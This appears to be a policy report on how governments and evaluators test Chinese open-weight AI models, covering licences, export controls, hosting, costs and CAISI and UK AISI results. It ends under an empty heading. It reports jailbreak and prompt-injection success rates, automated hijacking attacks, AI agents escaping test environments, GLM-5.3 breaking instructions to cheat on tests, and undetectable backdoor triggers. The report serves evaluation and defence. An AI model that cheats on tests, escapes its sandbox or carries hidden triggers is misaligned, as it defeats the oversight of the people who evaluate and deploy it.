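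Rules on cloud computing matter more. A French law of May 2024 calls for state bodies to keep especially sensitive data with cloud companies that foreign governments cannot force to hand it over. France's security certificate for such companies, SecNumCloud, limits non-European ownership. Secret test questions on chemical weapons could well count as sensitive data. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, might then have to run a large open-weight model on a certified French cloud, where advanced chips may be scarcer or more expensive than at Amazon or Microsoft. It also could not easily send the questions to an American developer's API.

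The European Commission opened a tender for cloud services in October 2025, worth up to €180 million over six years, and scored bidders on how independent they were of foreign control. A planned Cloud and AI Development Act could extend such criteria to other public buyers. An evaluator's lawyers should look at how the act treats rented chips, since an exception for the tested model would be of little use if the evaluator had nowhere to run the model.

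Sourcing rules can also apply to testers. The AI Office contracts out some of its testing, and in 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical work on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will require "sovereign assurance", or evaluation by domestic firms. They want UK AISI to help write the requirements and the national accreditation service to certify the firms. This would protect sensitive findings, but it could leave a small country with few firms able to test the most capable models, especially if American developers gave early access only to testers they already knew.

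### The ten-government network

Ten governments coordinate their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later.

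The members compare their testing methods because small differences can change a score. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and looked at why their results differed. In another, members tested a Mistral model and a Google model in ten languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili. The models, none of them Chinese, all had downloadable weights, so each institute could run its own copy without negotiating access.

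Much of the method is public. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, as open source, and several other national institutes, including the American one, use it. A Korean evaluator can therefore run a British test on DeepSeek's weights without UK AISI's permission.

The network's members do not share access to closed models. An agreement between Anthropic and UK AISI gives the Japanese institute no access, and the White House's September request concerned only Britain's testers because only they had early access to lose. Just Security proposes regular joint assessments among close partners, based on the network's methods. Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss bad results as American protectionism. For open-weight models, the proposal needs little more than money and staff. For API-only models, each developer would have to agree to more testers, and the White House might also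 have to agree if the models are American.

China is not a member of the network. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and includes Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Chinese researchers can use Inspect and the network's published papers, but they do not take part in the exercises that show why two laboratories get different scores for the same model. If a Chinese and a British report give different results for Llama or Qwen, it may therefore be unclear whether the model behaved differently or was tested differently.

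Even if China joined the network, American export controls would still apply to some hacking tests. A joint exercise with China would therefore have to start with open models and public benchmarks, as the network's first exercises did.

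## What access do Chinese developers and Beijing allow?

Chinese developers give foreign evaluators extensive access. As of early December 2026, anyone with enough hardware can download the leading models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and the usual licences place few limits on testing. But Alibaba keeps its most advanced Qwen models on its own servers. Beijing has also drafted export controls that could restrict some releases of weights without affecting API access. If Beijing used these controls to block the release of the strongest models' weights, evaluators abroad would have to send their test questions to the developer.

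### Which leading models are open-weight?

DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out as open-weight models in 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was already available for download in October, according to *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

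Alibaba is harder to classify. It has released more than 460 open Qwen models (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*), but the technology blog Interconnected notes that it has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. An evaluator who downloads a Qwen model may therefore be testing a weaker model than the one Alibaba sells.

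| Developer | Recent models | Can an evaluator download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Yes, though Z.ai also has closed models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | Yes, but commercial use needs written permission |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Many models, but not Qwen 3.6-Plus, which is API-only |
| ByteDance | Doubao and others | Some models |

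A developer can change its policy on publishing weights from one release to the next, usually for commercial reasons. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Alibaba has more to gain from keeping its best model closed because it has a large cloud business that needs customers.

### What the licences and service terms allow

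For the past two years, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have released open models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences, written for ordinary software, let anyone use, alter and redistribute the work for any purpose, and neither has a clause on benchmarks or security research. An evaluator may therefore remove a model's refusals, attack the model and publish the results without telling the developer. Some commercial software allows less. Oracle, for example, has long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results for its database without permission.

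Some newer licences are stricter. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, cites MiniMax M2.7, whose licence bans commercial use without written permission. A government institute's test is hardly commercial, but a company paid by a bank to test M2.7 might need permission. If so, it would have to tell MiniMax about the test before starting.

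Kimi K3 has its own licence, based on the MIT licence with added conditions for large businesses. Published descriptions of it mention no limits on testing or publishing results. The full text is about three kilobytes, which leaves little room for other conditions. On the model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot offers the weights for "research, deployment, and further innovation".

A rented copy of a model can carry more conditions than a downloaded one. Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with them. This doesn't stop CAISI from publishing a score, but it could be a problem for an American developer that tests a rented Kimi model, learns how a jailbreak works and uses the answers to improve its own model.

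In early 2025, DeepSeek's terms for its own service allowed customers to use the output for academic research and to train other models, a use American developers forbid. The terms also put disputes under Chinese law. DeepSeek may have changed them since, so an evaluator should save a copy of the version that applied on the day of the test.

### Renting Kimi K3 from an American host

The requirement that large hosts reach a separate agreement with Moonshot matters most to evaluators who cannot run K3 themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires at least 20 Nvidia H100 chips.

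The clause also covers derivative works, such as a retrained version of K3 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of the host and its affiliates, not just income from Kimi. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

According to IntuitionLabs, the condition does not apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. An evaluator therefore needs no agreement with Moonshot to run a private copy or to rent the model from a certified partner. A large cloud company's own safety team could also test K3 internally. If a host should have signed an agreement but did not, Moonshot could force it to withdraw the model during a test.

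So far, the clause has not made K3 hard to rent. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts. Three days later, Microsoft's cloud customers could use it through Fireworks, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3.

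A Chinese model bought through an American company may not run in the United States. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes real hosts, which run the weights on their own chips, from resellers, which forward requests to Moonshot or another provider. Together AI and DigitalOcean are real hosts. With a reseller, the evaluator's questions may go to Moonshot, which would raise the same export-control problems as using a Chinese API. An evaluator using a marketplace should choose the host in advance so that the software doesn't pick one automatically.

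Revenue sharing could also reveal information about a test. Moonshot and the large cloud companies had not agreed on what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that hosts bill for). A monthly total for all customers would reveal almost nothing about a test, but a breakdown by customer could show Moonshot that CAISI had used K3 heavily in a particular week, even if Moonshot never saw a prompt.

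These agreements also make it easier for Washington to block rented copies, and not only through sanctions. As Interconnected explains, the Commerce Department can prohibit certain "transactions" with companies from rival countries, and a contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction. A block is plausible because the White House has accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Self-hosting, even on rented chips, avoids most of the risk of a block.

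### Testing before the weights come out

For 11 days in July 2026, between K3's launch and the release of its weights, outsiders could test the model only through Moonshot. The company paused new sign-ups when demand exceeded its computing capacity, so some outsiders had no access. An evaluator who wants to test a model at launch therefore needs an account beforehand.

When an evaluator tests a model through a paid API account, the developer sees the test questions and the account's identity, payment details and network address. The evaluator can hide its name by using an ordinary-looking account, but the developer may still recognize it from the questions, since few customers ask for dozens of working exploits in a row.

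Testing K3 as an agent reveals even more to Moonshot. In these tests, the model issues commands, and the evaluator's software runs them and sends back the results. Moonshot's instructions require users to return each of the model's earlier messages in full, including its reasoning and tool requests. By the end of the test, Moonshot's server has received nearly everything needed to reconstruct the task and the model's attempt. An 11-day head start is a small benefit for exposing a benchmark that took months to build.

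If the service is in China, an evaluator should assume that the Chinese state could also read the test, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. This matters less for published exam questions than for a private collection of hacking tasks, which would show Beijing what a foreign government is worried about.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, an evaluator can ask its own copy the same questions it asked the hosted service. If the downloaded model answers requests that the service refused, filters around the service probably caused the refusals. Evaluators can't make this comparison for models that Alibaba offers only through its cloud.

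### Xi's speech and the July talks

Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after K3's launch. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks others read too much into Xi's line about open source. Xi made four main points, the second of which was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, so it covers much more than the release of weights. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

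Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some not yet released (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of Reuters' sources said that both closed and more open models were under discussion, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

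The same report described a possible system that Chinese legal experts had proposed in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would be either barred from publishing the most sensitive models or allowed to offer them only inside China.

### The October draft on AI exports

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. The Ministry of Commerce promised simpler licensing for new open-source exports and said most AI technology would remain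 free to export.

These exemptions help evaluators more with old models than with new ones. Beijing would not try to recall GLM-5.2 or K3, but a developer might need a licence to publish its next model's weights. The developer could still sell foreigners access to that model on Chinese servers without a licence. American controls took the opposite approach in June 2026, when the Commerce Department treated API access to Anthropic's models as an export.

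The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether these rules would cover general-purpose models that are good at hacking or only purpose-built hacking tools. If they cover general-purpose models, the ones foreign evaluators most need to examine would be the first to become unavailable for download.

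Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers while the ministries finish the rules. On October 22, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Public comment on the draft rules closed on November 15, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

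### Will the next strong models stay open?

The best evidence for continued openness is developers' recent releases. K3's weights came out less than three weeks after Reuters reported the July talks, and K3.1 Pro's came out after the October draft. Beijing could have stopped either release. Official policy also favours open models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In late November, People's Daily celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also reported that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had described the models as important research samples for institutions abroad, which suggests little hostility to foreign testing.

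China gains a good deal from its open models. Webster argues that they win goodwill, help startups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American developers' prices. They also let companies with too few chips reach customers through other people's servers. Chinese companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would cost them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

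The main reason to expect China to restrict open models is the risk of hacking. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thinks that once open models approach the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Webster also thinks this is possible, because criminals could use a Chinese model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. He is less convinced that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware.

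Z.ai's newest model is a partial test of this prediction. In September, an American developer rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet the weights stayed public. Either Beijing tolerates more risk than Witzke expects, or it was still preparing its response, since the draft with the clause on malicious code came out the following month.

Chinese developers seem more likely than not to keep releasing most of their models openly. Open release of the strongest models is much less certain, because Beijing has not yet had to decide a licence application under final rules. Alibaba's example also shows that a developer may close its best model without a government order. Evaluators can prepare by downloading important weights when they come out, even if they can't test them yet.

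If a future flagship model is available only through a Chinese API, American rules on exports and on paying banned suppliers will matter more to evaluators than they do now.

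## How are Chinese models tested in practice, and what do the tests leave out?

Evaluators usually test a Chinese model by downloading its weights and running them on chips they own or rent. CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. UK AISI took part in one and ran its own tests on two of the other models. Together, the results give a fairly good idea of how much these models could help a hacker who downloads them, but much less information about the apps and services that Chinese developers run, or about behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions.

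### From the download to the first test

The evaluator first downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, which publishes a checksum for each large file. A checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the evaluator computes the same code after the download, the file arrived intact. The check doesn't show whether the developer put something harmful in the file before uploading it.

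Files in some older formats for AI models can run commands when a program opens them. Kimi K3's weights come in a safer format that stores only numbers and labels. But the model also needs software to turn those numbers into answers, and some of that software may come from the developer. Instructions from the chipmaker AMD (2026) for starting K3 include a setting that lets the program run code supplied with the model. An evaluator who shares Homeland Security's worry about malware should read that code before using the setting.

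The evaluator then isolates the test. The model only produces text, and separate software acts on it, so the machine that holds the weights mainly needs protection from malicious code in the download. The evaluator can cut that machine's internet connection once the files have arrived. The machine that carries out the model's commands during a hacking test is more dangerous. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (August 2026) described recent cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. A closed network reduces that risk and also keeps the model from looking up a published solution.

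Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which can make the model slightly worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits instead of sixteen because it inferred from a listing on the marketplace OpenRouter that Z.ai itself served the eight-bit version. Testers have less to decide with K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company prepared the model for four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the four-bit release is the original model rather than a compressed copy.

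A mistake in the setup can look like a weakness in the model. To guard against this, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one on graduate-level science and one on mathematics, and got matching results. It also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The software that lets a model use tools can also affect scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source programs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and limits on the amount of text. Moonshot's own figures suggest that K3 is less sensitive to the choice of software, since it scored 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE with Moonshot's software and 67.3 with an alternative.

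### How much memory and money a test takes

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. One trillion parameters at one byte each need about 1,000 GB. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB, so a standard machine with eight of them has 1,128 GB. That leaves 128 GB for everything else, including the stored record of text the model has already processed. A long hacking test can fill that space quickly, especially if the evaluator runs several attempts at once.

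GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model of about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. K3 is four times larger but uses half as many bits for most of its parameters:

| Model | Precision | Memory for the weights | Chips that would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 8 bits | About 700 GB | Eight H200s, with about 430 GB to spare |
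| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 16 bits | About 1,400 GB | Sixteen H200s in two machines |
| Kimi K3 | Mostly 4 bits | 1,561 GB | Sixteen H200s, or eight newer chips with 288 GB each |

At half a byte per parameter, K3 would need 1,400 GB of memory. The real figure is higher because some parts of the model use sixteen bits per parameter and the four-bit numbers need extra scaling factors. AMD worked out the memory use for a machine with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GiB each (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Each chip holds 191 GiB of weights, which is more than an eighth of the total because every chip needs its own copy of certain parts. K3 needs another 14 GiB per chip to read a million tokens, which still leaves space for other software.

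Rental prices for such chips vary widely. The rental company Thunder Compute advertises older A100 and H100 chips from $1.09 an hour, though it quotes that price for the smaller Kimi K2.6 and K2.7. K3 would need about 24 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. At $1.09 each, these would cost about $26 an hour, or $4,400 a week. This is a low estimate, because the advertised price may apply only to the A100 and fast connections between machines cost extra. Both types of chip also have to convert K3's four-bit numbers as they run, which slows the test down.

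Each attempt at a test can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, based on the developers' list prices. A government institute can easily pay this, but a university group that needed a month to build and debug its tests would pay almost $19,000 just for the chips to run K3, even at the lowest price.

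### CAISI's first evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally. The widest gaps in ability were in programming and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

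In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material it was working on. When testers used a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. This claim depended on one American model, which cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His comment gives readers a reason to look closely at which models and tests CAISI chose, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong.

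CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores are more favourable to Moonshot than that description. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, but K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. K2 Thinking also scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5.

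CAISI also put politically sensitive questions to K2 Thinking in four languages. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but its answers in English matched only 7%. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### The eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, three months before the order to remove DeepSeek's products, and published its results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months.

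Most of the disagreement comes from a few benchmarks. V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions. It was one point behind on another science test and five behind on SWE-bench Verified. But it trailed by 14 points on a hacking benchmark, 16 on PortBench (which tests rewriting a program in another language) and 17 on ARC-AGI-2 (which tests abstract reasoning). On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

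CAISI weighted the five fields equally. For V4, hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted for much more than any single mathematics contest. Other equally reasonable weights could have produced a smaller gap. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only part of the benchmark.

The private benchmarks also make V4's results hard to interpret. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks secret, and only a few outsiders may have seen the set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used. If DeepSeek had trained on questions from public benchmarks, deliberately or not, V4 would do well on those benchmarks and badly on private ones, which is roughly what happened. But the same pattern would appear if the private tests happened to favour skills that American developers emphasize. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not select them based on V4's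 scores. Outsiders still can't judge whether PortBench is a fair test of programming, and CAISI could help by letting an independent group inspect it.

In UK AISI's tests, the size of the gap depended on the kind of task. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't among the best hacking models of its time. GLM-5.2 also did better on the short tasks than on the long attack. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lost track of its plan.

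CAISI's cost comparison for V4 again used a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one similar enough in ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. But CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts. It also used the developers' list prices, which matter to a customer of DeepSeek's API but not to a company that runs V4 on its own chips.

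### What the GLM-5.2 report added

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covered more kinds of risk than its reports on K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with the 60% CAISI had recorded for the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

CAISI also used a program that kept inventing new ways to hijack the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. This test is harder than one that uses public attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks without making it much safer in general.

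The biology results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The scores therefore don't distinguish a detailed wrong answer, which could waste a would-be attacker's time, from a correct one, which might be a serious danger.

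### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before the weights came out, so they could not test a downloaded copy. They said "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selective set of hacking tests, and they called the results preliminary. They didn't describe the setup. Moonshot may have limited the number of requests, or the institutes may have been reluctant to send their private tasks to a server they didn't control.

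One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 security holes in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the highest milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 holes. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, and the institutes didn't explain the change. That change is small enough that K3's lead over GLM-5.2 probably holds.

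The other test, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens in each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But attackers who run their own copy can try as often as they can afford. If the true rate were 10%, they would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The average step reached is therefore a poor measure of what a patient attacker could achieve.

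The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

K3's overall hacking score is less reliable than either test result. CAISI normally calculates this score from several benchmarks, but for K3 it had only ExploitBench. It gave K3 a wider margin of error, which accounts for the small number of tasks. But the method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so the margin can't account for the possibility that K3 is unusually bad at attacking browsers and better at other kinds of hacking.

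CAISI's own data show that this assumption can mislead. Mythos Preview outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on a collection of hacking puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%. An evaluator who had only the ExploitBench results would have judged GPT-5.5 much weaker at hacking.

In the test, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so refusals can't explain its lower scores. The security company Irregular reached a similar overall judgment. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 had solved tasks in CyScenarioBench, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular thought the best closed models were ahead more because they worked reliably over long tasks than because they knew more about hacking.

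UK AISI planned to test K3 again once its weights were released, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. As of early December, NIST's list of news and updates showed no fuller assessment of K3.

### Several evaluators test GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders couldn't run their own copies until the end of the month. On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

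*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has defended restricting its own strongest hacking models.

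Evaluators with less at stake also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test showing that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, had given a similar figure in its own description of the model.

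High scores can also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some of Irregular's tests. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would count a forbidden shortcut as skill. To find such cases, evaluators have to read the records of what the model did, which takes far longer than calculating a score.

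Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. The two models are the same size and run on the same chips. Yet CAISI's July results became a poor guide to Z.ai's best model within about a month, so an evaluator can't assume a new version is safe just because it closely resembles an old one.

### American models with their filters off

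The closed American models in the K3 test ran with their system-level safeguards off, as in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2. Turning these safeguards off requires the developers' help.

Leaving a model's safeguards on during testing can affect its score. In Moonshot AI's own comparison on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 35. But on 35% of the tasks, Fable 5's filters sent the work to an older model, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered Fable 5's score.

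Turning the filters off lets an evaluator measure what a model can do, but most customers can't use it that way. A criminal with an ordinary account would have trouble getting the best American models to step 28 of the simulated attack. But anyone with enough hardware could use K3 without outside filters as soon as Moonshot released the weights. K3 may therefore be a more immediate threat to a hospital's network than the American models, despite its lower score.

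CAISI did the opposite in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, running the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run on a private server. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but an American model's hacking score and its refusal rate therefore come from two different configurations, and combining them doesn't describe either one.

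CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals trained out, although anyone with the weights can make one. This probably matters little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards. It could matter more in biology, where the model refused some questions.

### What a downloaded copy can't show

A test of DeepSeek's weights does not cover what DeepSeek's app does with a user's data, any filters on the company's servers, or any hidden instructions that the service adds to each conversation. The jailbreak results from September 2025 apply only to the model itself. DeepSeek's own service may have blocked more of those requests, and it may also have censored more answers.

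CAISI's tests therefore can't confirm most of Homeland Security's reasons for banning DeepSeek, because those concerned the online service. Confirming them would require inspecting the app, as South Korea's intelligence service did.

Self-hosting also can't show that the developer serves the same model it published. Z.ai could improve the version on its API without releasing new weights, or run it at a different precision. CAISI wrote only that the eight-bit version "seems to be" the one that Z.ai serves. CAISI's results are therefore an estimate for a business that uses Z.ai's API.

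### What an API test can't rule out

An evaluator who uses the developer's API can't be sure which model answers, since the developer may replace the model or send difficult questions to a stronger version. Either can happen without bad intent, because developers often update their services for ordinary commercial reasons.

The evaluator can repeat some questions later to look for changes, but small changes are hard to detect. If a model answers about half of 100 questions correctly, two runs could differ by as much as 14 points by chance. A developer could make a model noticeably better or worse at hacking without changing its score by more than that.

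The institutes could not show that the version of K3 they tested in July was identical to the one Moonshot released on July 27. ExploitBench is public, so anyone with enough chips could run it on the released weights and compare the result with the earlier 32%. A similar score would make a major change less likely, but it couldn't rule out a change in some other skill.

A copy rented from another host has a similar weakness, because the host can lower the numerical precision to save money and a customer may not notice. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro without using the developers' own services. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do.

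### Behaviour that no test triggers

A backdoor is hard to find by any of these routes, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so if the trigger were a particular sequence of three tokens, an evaluator would have about four quadrillion sequences to try. A trigger could also be a date, a company's name or a combination of subjects.

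Having the weights helps somewhat because the evaluator can look for unusual patterns inside the model, which is impossible through an API. But no known method can prove that a large model has no backdoor.

Some conditional behaviour is easier to find if the evaluator knows what might trigger it. An ordinary programming benchmark wouldn't reveal the politically triggered flaws that CrowdStrike found in code written by DeepSeek-R1, because the benchmark's tasks don't mention subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong. The flaws may be an accidental result of training, but they would still endanger the user.

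In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, but none on backdoors, even though CAISI's duties include looking for them.

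## What is lost when foreign models are tested late or not at all?

The bans explain only a small part of the gap in public testing of Chinese models. Officials in Washington held some results back, CAISI has little money, and Chinese developers publish almost nothing about safety. As a result, businesses use models whose weaknesses nobody has described in public. Linking a missing test to a particular attack is much harder, and the 2026 breaches of South Korean banks do not establish such a link.

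### Why results are missing

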